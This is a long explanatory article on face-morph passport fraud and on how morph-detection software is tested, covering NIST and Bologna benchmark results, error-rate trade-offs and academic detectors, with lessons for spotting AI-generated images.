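# What the arms race over face-morph detection implies for detecting AI-generated content

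## How one photo can pass for two people, and how detectors are scored

A face morph is a portrait that blends photographs of two people, sometimes more, so that it resembles each of them. Film studios and psychologists used the technique for decades before it became a security concern, when passports gained a chip with a digital photo inside and border gates gained software to compare that photo with the traveller's face. Passports rest on the principle that one document belongs to one person, which the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for passport standards, calls the unique link. The University of Reading's *The Morphing Attack* explains that a morph breaks this link because one passport photo then fits two people.

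Researchers have built detectors for morphs since 2014, while the tools for making morphs have moved from image warping to generative AI. This has produced a long public record of government tests, real fraud and new laws. The record is relevant to the wider problem of detecting AI-generated pictures, video and sound because both problems raise the questions of how well a detector works on a generation method absent from its training data and how much a trusted original helps for comparison.

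### The fraud

A criminal who cannot safely travel under their own name works with an accomplice who has a clean record and looks somewhat like them. They blend their photos, and the accomplice submits the result to the passport office as an ordinary portrait. The officer at the counter accepts it as a reasonable likeness of the accomplice. The state then issues a passport with the accomplice's name and the blended face. The criminal carries it to the border, where an officer or an automated gate matches the criminal to the photo.

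Ferrara and Franco (2022) point out in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* that the photo must look enough like the accomplice, with no suspicious defects, to satisfy a human official, and must also match both people when the gate's software compares them. The passport itself is genuine and unaltered, so it passes every optical and electronic check of its integrity. In an older fraud, someone replaces the printed portrait in a passport booklet. ISO/IEC's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025) notes that this leaves the image in the chip unchanged, so an officer who reads the chip can compare it with the page. A morph appears in both places, so that comparison doesn't reveal it.

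Applicants can get a morph into a passport because they supply the photo. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2020 the United Kingdom let people upload a picture to renew a passport, New Zealand did the same for visas, and most European countries took a paper print. A print is no safer than an upload, because the office scans it, and printing and scanning remove much of the fine detail that might have revealed a morph. Trusted capture, in which the applicant cannot alter or swap the photo before the authority receives it, prevents this for new passports, but those already issued stay valid for up to ten years.

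Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014) first showed, in *The Magic Passport*, that commercial face recognition software can match one morphed photo to several people. They made twelve morphs from portraits in the AR Face Database, a public research collection. Five blended two men, five blended two women, one blended a man and a woman, and one blended three men. The researchers tested the morphs on two products, Neurotechnology's VeriLook SDK 5.4 and Luxand SDK 4.0. Every morph matched everyone who had contributed to it.

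Twelve images prove that the attack is possible but are too few to show much about how often it succeeds. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) ran a much larger test, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face recognition. They made 40,799 morphs automatically, pairing people by sex, place of birth and age to within a year. Of these, 21,393 (52.4%) matched other photos of both people on every one of several algorithms. The paired people did not necessarily look alike. Real fraudsters would choose each other with more care, so their morphs might succeed more often.

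### Known cases

In September 2018 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the Peng! collective, an activist group, had smuggled a photomontage into a passport. According to Regula, a company that sells tools for checking identity documents, the activists blended a photo of one of their members with one of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief, and received an authentic German passport. Regula also says it first encountered the fraud in 2011, three years before the academic paper. That is a vendor's recollection, but fraudsters probably did use the technique before researchers published on it.

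The Peng! passport was a political stunt, but the cases in Slovenia were commercial. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) summarises a September 2021 account by Matjaž Torkar, who said the airport police in Ljubljana had found more than 40 cases in twelve months. Albanian citizens were obtaining Slovenian passports through a professional service, which also offered a travel route to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw.

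Nobody knows how many more there are. Busch's slides put the total at more than 1,000 reported cases, without a breakdown. A survey by iMARS, an EU-funded research project on manipulated identity photos, suggests far fewer. It covered 20 agencies in 19 countries. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reports that about half of them had never found a morph, while the rest had found between one and five. That makes about fifty cases at most, barely more than one airport found in a year. Either cases cluster heavily where a broker is at work, or the Ljubljana police looked harder than other agencies. Some of the surveyed agencies had logged over a hundred cases of other kinds of photo manipulation.

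Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, state that the prevalence of morphs is unknown and that the detected cases came to light through ordinary border and immigration work. The iMARS agencies likewise found most of theirs by eye. Such counts depend on how alert the officers were. Ferrara and Franco explain that nobody can produce a much better count because successful morphs go undetected.

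### Three families of morph

The oldest morphing methods use facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Software finds these points in both photos, warps the two faces until the points coincide, and averages the colours. Where points are missing or misplaced, the faces do not quite overlap, which leaves faint ghost outlines, typically around the hair, ears and neck. The irises can also show doubled edges or reflections. Averaging tends to blur the skin and flatten the contrast.

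The second family of morphs comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces faces, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real photographs. After training, the generator can turn a list of numbers into a face, and a list between those of two people produces a face between theirs. This method doesn't need to align landmarks, so the ghost outlines mostly disappear. *Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2019) reports missing or deformed features and blurred patches instead. The first GAN morphs measured 64 by 64 pixels, too small for a passport photo, which needs at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Within a couple of years researchers had reached 1,024 by 1,024. According to Ferrara and Franco, landmark methods were still better at keeping the result similar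 to both contributors.

Diffusion models, the newest family, learn to remove noise from images step by step, so they can build a face from pure noise, guided by a description. If the description mixes two people, the face does too. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told a European Association for Biometrics workshop in May 2026 that these morphs, though imperfect, lack the flaws of older kinds and are the hardest to detect. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports his talk. The traces left for a detector to find are presumably in the picture's fine texture and noise, where a passport officer would not see them.

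Not every morph shows these traces. Ngan and Grother show examples in which touching up, printing and scanning removed some or all of the visible defects. Scherhag and colleagues warned in 2019 that a classifier trained on automatically made morphs may learn to detect the shadows around the iris left by one poorly designed program, and learn very little about morphs in general.

### Why good face recognition accepts morphs

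A face recognition system converts a photo into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for photos of the same person. It then computes a similarity score for two photos and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Scherhag and colleagues illustrate the effect of a morph with one pair of people and one commercial system, whose threshold was 0.5. The two people scored only 0.03 against each other, but four photos of them scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against their morph, so all four matched it.

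Ngan and colleagues plotted many algorithms by accuracy on ordinary photos and by the share of morphs that matched both contributors, and found that the more accurate algorithms tended to be more vulnerable. Busch calls this the morphing attack paradox. The way operators set the match threshold explains it. They usually fix the rate at which strangers may match, say one time in 10,000. A mediocre algorithm gives some pairs of strangers fairly high scores, so the threshold has to be high. A morph that is only half the right person may fall short of it, but so will many honest travellers with an old photo or a new beard. A very good algorithm gives strangers scores near zero, so the threshold can be low enough to accept honest travellers despite ten years of ageing, and that same tolerance lets the morph through.

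This tendency may weaken. At the 2026 workshop, Annalisa Franco, one of the three researchers behind the 2014 experiment, presented early results suggesting that face recognition systems are resisting morphs better, though the morphs are improving too.

Any single figure for vulnerability also depends on what counts as success, so someone selling detectors could quote a high figure and someone selling border gates a low one for the same morphs. The ISO/IEC standard therefore defines morphing attack potential, a table that gives the share of morphs that match both contributors in at least *r* attempts on at least *c* different systems. In Busch's example, with four systems and five photos of each person, 85% of the morphs beat at least one system at least once, and 28% beat all four systems with all five photos.

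### How well people do

A detector, human or machine, can face either of two tasks. In single-image morphing attack detection (S-MAD), it has to decide from one photo alone whether that photo is a morph, as when an office handles a first passport application. In differential detection (D-MAD), it also has a reference, a second photo of the person that is known to be genuine, such as one a border gate has just taken.

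Rancha Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, gave both tasks to border guards, passport and visa staff, document examiners and face comparison experts from more than 40 countries. Experts had removed the visible defects from many of the morphs beforehand. Guessing would average 50% on either task. With a reference photo, 469 observers averaged 64.1% accuracy over 400 pairs of photos. Without one, 410 observers averaged 59.0% over 180 photos.

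With a reference image, individual scores ranged from 19.75% to 99.5%. Face comparison experts did best as a group, at 72.6%, while border guards reached 64.7% and students with no relevant background 56.9%. Years of training in facial examination made no statistically significant difference. Practice seemed to help, with average accuracy rising from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the fourth hundred. But the platform kept showing people their scores, feedback that border guards don't get at work, and Rancha Godage and colleagues concede that this may have influenced the improvement.

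The evidence on whether a briefing helps people spot morphs is mixed. In experiments from 2017 by David Robertson, now at the University of Strathclyde, and colleagues, people who had not been told about morphing accepted 68% of evenly blended morphs as a match. Scherhag and colleagues report that the figure fell to 21% after a briefing and conclude that training makes a huge difference. But the groups were small (28 and 42 people), and only the briefed group could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". At the May 2026 workshop, Robertson reported that untrained observers accept just over two-thirds of 50/50 morphs, and that telling them about the fraud improves that by only 10 percent. In a test with online workers summarised by Rancha Godage and colleagues, accuracy was 58.3% without training and 59.2% with it. The drop to 21% therefore looks like an outlier. Robertson advises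 choosing staff with a natural gift for recognising unfamiliar faces, known as super-recognisers.

Rancha Godage and colleagues also ran four algorithms on the same kinds of image. The single-image algorithms scored between 57% and 73%, modestly better than people, who scored 54% to 58%. One differential algorithm, which compares embeddings, scored about 98%. The other scored exactly 50% because it labelled every photo a morph, so it caught all the morphs but also flagged all the genuine photos.

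### Miss rates, false alarms and a million applications

That useless algorithm and a coin toss have the same average accuracy, so researchers report two error rates separately. The miss rate (MACER in the ISO/IEC standard) is the share of morphs that a detector passes as genuine. The false alarm rate (BSCER) is the share of genuine photos, called bona fide images, that it flags as morphs. Older papers, including those by Rancha Godage and by Ngan, call these rates APCER and BPCER.

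A detector's miss rate and false alarm rate mean little separately. The detector gives each photo a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so test results usually state the miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate, often 1%. NIST also reports results this way, testing detectors on morphs their developers have never had access to.

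Many research papers instead report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. This single number is useful for ranking methods, but it is a misleading description of a working system because hardly any passport office would choose that threshold. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5% would flag about 50,000 of every million genuine photos.

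Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, and 100 of them contain morphs. Its detector catches 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, so it catches 72 morphs and misses 28. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine photos, which is 9,999 people. Of the 10,071 flagged applications, only 72 contain morphs, or about one in 140.

If *p* is the share of morphs among all photos, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are morphs is p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f). When *p* is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator, so a better miss rate barely helps. Catching all 100 morphs would only raise the share to one in 101. Cutting false alarms helps more. For half of the flags to be right, with the catch rate still at 72%, the false alarm rate would have to drop from one in 100 to about one in 14,000.

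The figure of 100 morphs is an assumption, and the share of correct flags depends heavily on it. One flag in 15 would be right with 1,000 morphs in the million, but only about one in 1,400 with ten. Nobody knows the true number, so no office can say in advance how likely a flag from its detector is to be right.

Ngan and colleagues assume that people will almost always review flagged photos, here 10,071 of them, and warn that this may take real effort. Rancha Godage's observers, judging single digital images, missed 38% of morphs and wrongly flagged 45% of genuine photos. Reviewers who had only the photo and erred as often would clear 28 of the 72 morphs that the detector had caught and still suspect about 4,500 honest applicants. This estimate assumes that people and software make unrelated mistakes, which is generous if the same photos are hard for both.

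In practice reviewers can use other evidence. Ngan and Grother suggest inspecting the image file's metadata, comparing the picture with the applicant's earlier passport photos and, if doubt remains, asking the applicant to come in for a new photo. They also advise choosing the threshold based on the consequences of a flag. An office with few investigators should set it high enough that staff can clear each day's alarms, and accept more misses. Where applicants enrol remotely and a flag only means a trip to a staffed office, the threshold can be much lower, though many honest people will have to make that trip.

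## NIST's test on morphs that developers have never seen

Developers who test a detector on their own morphs tend to overestimate its accuracy, because the detector has usually trained on similar ones. In NIST's public test, now called FATE MORPH, developers don't choose the photos. Anyone in the world has been able to enter for free since June 2018. Entrants send compiled software, which NIST runs on its own machines, and they never get the photos.

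### How the test works

For each photo, the software returns a yes-or-no decision and a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the photo is a morph. In the test's single-image track, the software gets only that photo. In the differential track, it also gets a genuine photo of one of the two people in the morph, which stands in for the picture a border gate would take.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) describes three tiers of morph. The lowest tier held 1,183 morphs from a website that anyone can use, many with visible flaws. The middle tier came from automated methods published by academics, in sets of 171 to 12,752 images. The top tier included 323 morphs made by hand with commercial software, 108 from the University of Lincoln, and 61 that NIST had printed and scanned.

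NIST measured false alarms on 1,047,389 genuine police mugshots and 871,984 genuine visa photos. A 1% false alarm rate on the mugshots would mean more than 10,000 flagged photos, so NIST can also measure much lower rates without the result depending on a few odd photos.

Many morphing programs are free to download, so a developer can train on their output without ever seeing NIST's images. Keeping the test photos sealed therefore doesn't guarantee that the morphs are unfamiliar. Ngan and Grother report that the test also includes morphs made with methods that NIST keeps secret. Results on those morphs better indicate how well a detector will handle an unseen generator, meaning a morphing method absent from its training data.

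NIST adds new kinds of morph to the test as they appear. By November 2022 it included morphs made by a GAN. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that Mei Ngan, the lead author of NIST's morph reports, said at the May 2026 biometrics workshop that NIST had recently added two methods based on diffusion models.

### The results in 2020

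Three universities submitted all the detectors in the March 2020 report: Hochschule Darmstadt in Germany, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and the University of Bologna. At a 1% false alarm rate, their single-image detectors missed at least 88% of morphs in every digital set, with one exception. The table gives miss rates for Bologna's single-image detector and Darmstadt's differential detector, the best on the differential track. A dash marks sets that NIST had not yet run on that track.

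| Morphs | Bologna, single-image, 1% false alarms | Bologna, single-image, 10% false alarms | Darmstadt, differential, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a public website | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Automated, whole images averaged | 100% | 76% | 16% |
| Automated, "Combined" method | 91% | 22% | – |
| Automated, Bologna's own method | 5% | 0% | – |
| Made by hand with commercial software | 100% | 97% | 9% |

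The website morphs are the easiest for a person to spot, yet every single-image detector missed at least 99% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. NIST ranks morphs in tiers by how they look to people, but software evidently relies on other clues.

The exception was Bologna's detector, which missed only 5% of morphs made with Bologna's own published technique. NIST had used source photos that the developers had never seen, so the detector hadn't memorised the pictures. Ngan and colleagues concluded that developers can train a detector to recognise one morphing process, and that they need to test it on others.

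Even this success may be partly due to quirks in the photos. At the threshold its developers chose, the detector also flagged 64% of the genuine photos used to make these morphs, compared with 9% of the mugshots and 1% of the visa photos. It was probably reacting to something besides the blending, perhaps the camera or the file processing. The 5% miss rate doesn't reflect these errors because NIST used the mugshots to calculate false alarms for that figure.

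Printing and scanning then undid much of the gain. NIST printed some of the Bologna morphs on a photo printer and scanned them back in at 300 pixels per inch. At its developers' threshold, Bologna's detector had caught all of these morphs as digital files, but it missed 49% of the scanned versions. Most of the other detectors flagged nearly every scanned photo, genuine or not. The set had only 61 morphs and 64 genuine photos, so the percentages are rough, but a jump from zero to about 30 missed morphs is too large to be chance.

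At a 10% false alarm rate, Darmstadt's differential detector, which builds on face recognition, did far better than any single-image detector, missing between 2% and 16% of morphs across the six sets. At that rate, a passport office with a million applications would have to investigate about 100,000 honest people. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector missed practically every morph in all six sets.

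The early results also show that a threshold set on one collection of photos can work poorly on another. At the threshold its developers chose, the Darmstadt detector flagged 2% of the genuine photos used to make some of the automated morphs and 41% of those used to make the handmade ones. In a June 2020 update, Ngan and colleagues added a first study of image resolution. With the threshold unchanged, some single-image detectors raised fewer false alarms on higher-resolution photos but missed more morphs. An office that tuned its detector on small, compressed photos could therefore miss more morphs after it began accepting higher-quality photos.

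### Progress since then

NIST has used the same 323 handmade morphs since the test began, so they give a rough measure of progress. *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022), a set of conference slides, compares results from three dates, all at a 1% false alarm rate. In September 2019 all four entries missed every handmade morph. Two years later the best of 19 entries still missed 98.5%. In November 2022 the best of 28 entries, a differential detector from the German security company secunet, missed 35.7%. The next best missed 95.4%, and secunet's first attempt had missed every one.

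Across twelve sets of morphs, the new secunet detector missed between 9% and 36%. The sets included GAN morphs and printed and scanned ones, so the improvement wasn't limited to one method. A single-image detector from West Virginia University did about as well on some sets, missing roughly 10% to 40%, but it missed 97.5% of the handmade morphs.

But the secunet detector missed every morph when Ngan and colleagues lowered the allowed false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. Some genuine pairs of photos evidently scored as high as any morph, so a threshold high enough to clear 99.9% of genuine pairs also cleared every morph.

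In August 2025 NIST published guidance for agencies considering detectors, with results for both tracks at a 1% false alarm rate. The best single-image detectors catch up to 100% of morphs if they were trained on examples from the same software, but their accuracy can fall to well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best differential detectors catch between 72% and 90%, whether the morphing software is public or secret.

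Ngan and Grother attribute the difference to what each kind of detector examines. Single-image detectors look for traces that common morphing methods leave, and a new method can leave different ones. Differential detectors mostly compare the identity of the two faces. The 100% figure alone is nearly useless to a passport office, because the criminal chooses the morphing software and the office doesn't know which software that was.

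Ngan gave a similar figure in May 2026, saying that one of the leading differential detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs at one false alarm in a hundred. This is the bottom of the range that NIST gave nine months earlier, but detectors may still have improved, because the earlier range covered the best cases and the test has been getting harder as NIST adds new morphs. Ngan argued that the best systems are very close to being useful in practice, and suggested that agencies run them in the background and investigate flagged photos afterwards. Such a trial wouldn't delay travellers, and it might give agencies their first decent estimate of how many morphs they receive.

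secunet gives higher figures for its newest detector. In its account of its NIST results, the detector caught 82% of manually made morphs at a false alarm rate of about 1%, and 94% at about 4%. This is a vendor's selection from NIST's data, and it covers one type of morph. If NIST's set of handmade morphs hasn't changed since 2022, the share caught at 1% has risen from 64% to 82%, which is a substantial gain for a set that defeated every detector in 2019.

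In the earlier example of a million applications containing 100 morphs, raising the detection rate from 82% to 94% would catch 12 more morphs but wrongly flag about 30,000 more people, or 2,500 for each extra morph. That might be acceptable at a border gate, where an officer can check a flagged traveller in a minute, but probably not at an office that has to open an investigation each time.

NIST's most recent report came out on 9 January 2026 and added another secunet detector. The accuracy table on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page now compares detectors by their miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms per million genuine applications, compared with 10,000 at 1%. This is a much harder standard. In 2022 the best detector missed about a third of morphs or fewer at a 1% false alarm rate, but all of them at 0.1%. A good catch rate at 1%, such as Ngan's 72% or secunet's 82%,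 is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do at 0.3%.

### Can face recognition do the job itself?

A separate part of the test measures whether face recognition software can reject morphs without a dedicated detector. One 2022 entry came close, matching only 4.8% of morphs to both contributors, but it also failed to match 11.2% of genuine pairs of photos. A later version by the same team failed on only 1.2% of genuine pairs but matched 39% of morphs to both contributors.

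Ngan's graphs for five leading commercial developers, including Idemia and Cognitec, showed that their products' error rates on ordinary photos had dropped sharply over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all. These findings seem to conflict with the more hopeful early results that Annalisa Franco presented at the same workshop. Ngan's comparison covers a longer period and names the products, so it deserves more weight for now. She suggested that if developers learn to tell identical twins apart, the same software may also reject morphs.

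Face recognition can also help detect morphs when an office searches its whole database of past applicants. Ngan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the two highest similarity scores from such a search. A genuine renewal photo should match the applicant's old photos very strongly, while a morph should match them less well and may also bring up the other person in the morph. The method worked at low false alarm rates for renewals but not for first-time applicants, who have no old photos in the database.

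### What the test leaves out

Ngan and colleagues warned in 2020 against treating their results as a forecast of how detectors would perform in real use. NIST decides how many morphs go into its test, so the results can't be used to estimate how many reach passport offices.

The test also gives limited guidance on old passports. The photo in a ten-year passport may be nearly ten years older than the one taken at the gate, and Ngan and Grother caution that ageing can affect a differential detector's score. Grother, Ngan and Watson found in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that face searches fail gradually more often as the gap between photos grows from 10 to 15 years, and much more often for people first photographed as teenagers. Differential detectors usually build on the same face recognition technology, so they probably also make more mistakes on older photos. NIST plotted how the scores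 of genuine pairs varied with the time between photos in 2020, but its main tables give one false alarm rate for each collection, which could hide a much higher rate among people whose passports are about to expire.

A more serious gap is that the morphs in the test aren't adapted to the detector. NIST makes or collects them in advance and runs every entry on the same images. A criminal with access to a detector could make several morphs, test them all and submit the one with the lowest score. Suppose a detector catches 72% of morphs and each attempt is independent. Someone who can test five morphs then has an 81% chance of finding at least one that passes. Real attempts with the same two faces would not be independent, so the true figure would be different, but the miss rate for unselected morphs would still understate the criminal's chance of success.

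Publishing the results may help attackers choose which kind of morph to use, because the 2020 report lists miss rates for each named set. In a different test, of masks and printed photos held up to cameras, Grother and colleagues said NIST had chosen not to disclose which types of attack were hardest to detect. Their slides describe single-image detection as "impossible when attacker covers tracks", which is blunter than NIST's later guidance, and recommend trusted capture.

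### Why a second public test gives better results

The University of Bologna runs its own public test, the Bologna Online Evaluation Platform, and the iMARS project used it to set targets for its researchers. A single-image detector had to keep false alarms below 8% while missing no more than 10% of morphs. The limit on false alarms for differential detectors was 6%. Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform, image quality research results encouraging* reports that the project met both targets on all of its benchmarks. Six project partners submitted 34 single-image algorithms, and four submitted ten differential ones.

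This looks much better than NIST's verdict on single-image detectors, but the targets are far easier. At a false alarm rate of 8%, an office with a million applications would flag about 80,000 honest people, eight times as many as at 1%. Allowing more false alarms can greatly lower a detector's miss rate. In the 2020 NIST test, Bologna's own detector missed 91% of the "Combined" morphs at a 1% false alarm rate, but only 22% at 10%. The main measures listed on *Single-image Morph Attack Detection*, a page from BioLab, the Bologna laboratory that runs the platform, fix the miss rate at 10%, 5% or 1% and report the resulting false alarms. NIST fixes the false alarm rate and reports the misses, so comparing the headline numbers takes some care.

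The two tests are also good at measuring different things. Bologna's main iMARS set for single-image detectors has 25,200 morphs from 16 algorithms but only 300 genuine photos, and a second set has 205. One false alarm among 300 photos changes the false alarm rate by a third of a percentage point, so the platform couldn't reliably measure the 0.3% rate that NIST now uses. The platform's strength is its morphs. A detector that caught only clumsy morphs would do badly on its "hard" subset of 6,522, which three commercial face recognition systems all matched to both contributors in comparisons with ten photos of each person.

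Bologna's genuine photos in these sets are sharp, well lit and taken from the front, but many of NIST's are not. NIST's visa photos average 61 pixels between the eyes. The webcam photos it pairs with them on the differential track average 38 and often have cluttered backgrounds. But BioLab's *Differential Morph Attack Detection* page describes a set of gate photos taken in real or simulated border conditions, so Bologna's and NIST's photos differ less on that track.

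Familiarity with the morphs probably matters too. The iMARS project created them, and its own partners built the detectors that met the targets. Developers can resubmit to most of Bologna's benchmarks after 15 days and learn a little about the hidden images from each round of scores. The project also had 34 algorithms from six partners, which gave it many chances to find one that suited a particular benchmark, though this doesn't mean anyone cheated.

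Bologna and NIST also treat software failures differently. If a detector can't process a photo, Bologna counts the photo as flagged, so a failure on a morph counts as a success and a failure on a genuine photo as a false alarm. In 2020 NIST left these failures out of both error rates and listed them separately. This makes little difference for most detectors, but one of Darmstadt's failed to process 61% of the morphs in two of NIST's sets.

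BioLab accepts software built to NIST's specifications, so a developer can enter the same detector in both tests. An agency buying a detector could ask the vendor for results from both tests on the same version, including the miss rate at a false alarm rate its staff can handle.

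## Single-image detectors trained on one kind of morph and tested on others

NIST doesn't release its test photos, so outsiders can see that single-image detectors do badly on morphs made with unfamiliar software but can't examine the failures. Academic researchers use public collections instead. They train a detector on morphs from one tool, test it on morphs from several others and publish the error for each tool.

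### The standard experiment

Many of these studies share the same training data, SMDD. Naser Damer and colleagues introduced it in *Privacy-friendly Synthetic Data for the Development of Face Morphing Attack Detectors* (2022), because privacy law makes it hard to share photos of real people. They generated 500,000 synthetic faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic portraits, and kept 50,000 with good image-quality scores for the training set. Half of these stand in for bona fide images. From the other half they made 15,000 morphs, all with one landmark script from an online tutorial for the OpenCV image library.

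*SYN-MAD 2022* (Huber, Boutros and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that allowed no other training data. Six teams submitted seven valid detectors. The organisers built the test set, MAD22, from sharp, evenly lit frontal photos of 102 people in the Face Research Lab London collection (FRLL). They used face recognition software to find the most similar same-sex pairs and morphed them with five tools. Three of the tools use landmarks: the OpenCV script again, a commercial program called FaceMorpher, and the website WebMorph. The other two, MIPGAN-I and MIPGAN-II, use GANs and optimise the generated face to resemble both people. The set has 4,483 morphs but only 204 genuine photos, two of each person. The teams didn't know which tools or photos the organisers would use.

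The table gives the EER of four entries on each tool. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | OpenCV (the training tool) | FaceMorpher | WebMorph | MIPGAN-I | MIPGAN-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphHRNet (winner) | 5.7% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 15.3% | 10.4% |
| Con-Text Net A | 17.5% | 0.0% | 26.2% | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| Con-Text Net B | 22.7% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 30.3% | 29.4% |
| Xception | 7.3% | 0.6% | 14.6% | 36.9% | 44.5% |

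Xception did well on two landmark tools but was close to guessing on MIPGAN-II. MorphHRNet was much steadier, but it did worse at a 1% false alarm rate, which a passport office might use. At that rate it missed 84% to 90% of the WebMorph and GAN morphs. It also missed 67% of the OpenCV morphs, even though its training morphs came from the same script. The organisers ranked the entries at a 20% false alarm rate, which is far too high for a passport office.

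MorphHRNet also had an unintended advantage. Its developers trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version that did best on a validation set, which included other researchers' morphs of FRLL photos. The test morphs were made from the same photos. Xception's developers also checked their network on those researchers' morphs, but it still failed on the GAN morphs.

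### Why a new tool defeats the detector

Training reduces a neural network's errors on the examples it gets, so the network ends up relying on whatever separates morphs from genuine photos most easily. If all the morphs come from one script, that is likely to be a side effect of the script. For a landmark tool, it could be the smoothed skin or faint seams left by averaging two photos. A GAN doesn't average photos, so a detector that responds to seams and smoothing may score a GAN morph the same as a genuine photo.

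The competition's anonymous entry is an extreme case. It measured how a picture changes when compressed as a JPEG, and the team warned that it would only work on images very like the training morphs. Its EER was 33% on OpenCV morphs, 65% on FaceMorpher and 81% on WebMorph. An EER above 50% means that the detector tends to rate morphs as more genuine than real photos.

More training on the same data can make this worse. Con-Text Net A and B had the same design, but A trained for 18 epochs and B for 22. B did worse on every tool except FaceMorpher, where both had an EER of zero, and its error on GAN morphs was more than double A's. Since B did worse even on OpenCV morphs, the extra epochs probably fitted it more closely to SMDD's synthetic faces as well as to the script. This is only one pair of runs, and some of the difference may be chance.

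Training on SMDD may also make detectors worse at spotting GAN morphs. The "genuine" photos in SMDD are unaltered StyleGAN2 faces, and MIPGAN-II makes its morphs with StyleGAN2. A network trained on SMDD might learn to treat the fine texture of StyleGAN2 images as a sign that a photo is genuine. That would explain why Xception did worst on MIPGAN-II. But MorphHRNet did better on MIPGAN-II than on MIPGAN-I, which uses the older StyleGAN, so this can't be the full explanation.

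Damer and colleagues concluded that SMDD was very effective training data even against unknown morphing techniques. The competition results support this for a few combinations of detector and tool, but not in general.

### Training without any morphs

If a detector trained on one tool's morphs learns features that don't carry over to other morphs, researchers can try training it without morphs. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *SRL-MAD*, trained a detector only on SMDD's genuine class and had it score how much a new photo differs from those faces.

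SRL-MAD uses a Fourier transform to split an image into patterns of different frequencies, from coarse shapes to fine detail. In natural photos, the strength of these patterns falls as they get finer, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes: log S(f) ≈ a + b log f, where S(f) is the strength at frequency f. SRL-MAD fits this line to each photo and subtracts it, which leaves whatever is unusual about that photo. It then divides the remainder into rings, one for each range of frequencies, and learns how much weight to give each part of a ring. It condenses the rings into three numbers, for coarse, medium and fine detail, and combines those into a single score.

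SRL-MAD's average EER over nine test sets was 4.8%, compared with 14.3% and 23.6% for two earlier methods of the same type. On three of the sets it was zero. But the error on morphs from a single tool varied widely with the source photos. On FaceMorpher morphs, the EER was 0.1% when the faces came from FRLL and 16.5% when they came from FERET, an older collection. On StyleGAN2 morphs, it was 13.0% for FRLL and 1.9% for FERET. A change of camera or file processing can evidently raise a detector's error as much as a change of generator. SRL-MAD may be especially sensitive to such changes because SMDD's genuine faces are synthetic, so it never trained on a real photograph. Paulo and colleagues suggest training on a larger set of genuine faces.

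Marija Ivanovska and colleagues at the University of Ljubljana took a middle course with SelfMAD. They alter genuine images to imitate the damage that morphing does to pixels and frequencies, and train the network to recognise that damage. They don't use a morphing program, so the network can't learn one program's quirks. Ivanovska told the May 2026 workshop that this made the detector more robust to high-quality morphs, according to Biometric Update. A successor, SelfMAD++, had an average EER of about 1% on the nine sets where SRL-MAD had 4.8%. Paulo and colleagues attribute its lead to the imitated traces, which give it some information about attacks. But researchers have to guess which traces to imitate, and a new generator might leave none of them.

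### Adapting a model that links images and text

Other researchers start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a huge number of internet pictures and their captions. CLIP converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, designed so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. It can therefore act as a morph detector with no further training. A researcher writes one sentence describing a genuine face and another describing a morph, and the software checks which sentence's list is closer to the photo's.

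Patwardhan, Ramachandra and Venkatesh (2025), in *Empowering Morphing Attack Detection using Interpretable Image-Text Foundation Model*, tried ten such pairs of sentences and found that short ones generally worked better. When CLIP used the best pair and missed 10% of morphs, it wrongly flagged 30% of genuine digital photos. It wrongly flagged 43% of genuine photos printed at high quality and scanned, and 91% of those from a lower-quality printer. The last result is no better than chance, since flagging 90% of all photos at random would also catch 90% of morphs.

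MADation, a 2025 method by Eduarda Caldeira and colleagues, adapts CLIP to detect morphs. It uses LoRA, which freezes CLIP's original weights and trains small additional matrices beside them, so that a modest dataset can adjust the model without erasing its earlier training. Published results for MADation differ widely. On MorDIFF, a public set of 1,000 diffusion morphs, one 2026 paper reports an EER of 1.1% and another reports 24%, both after training on SMDD. Differences in model version, training or image cropping might explain the gap. In *Training the Machine*, Ferryman (2026) advises asking which dataset and conditions produced any near-zero error rate, and the MADation results are a reason to ask who ran the test as well.

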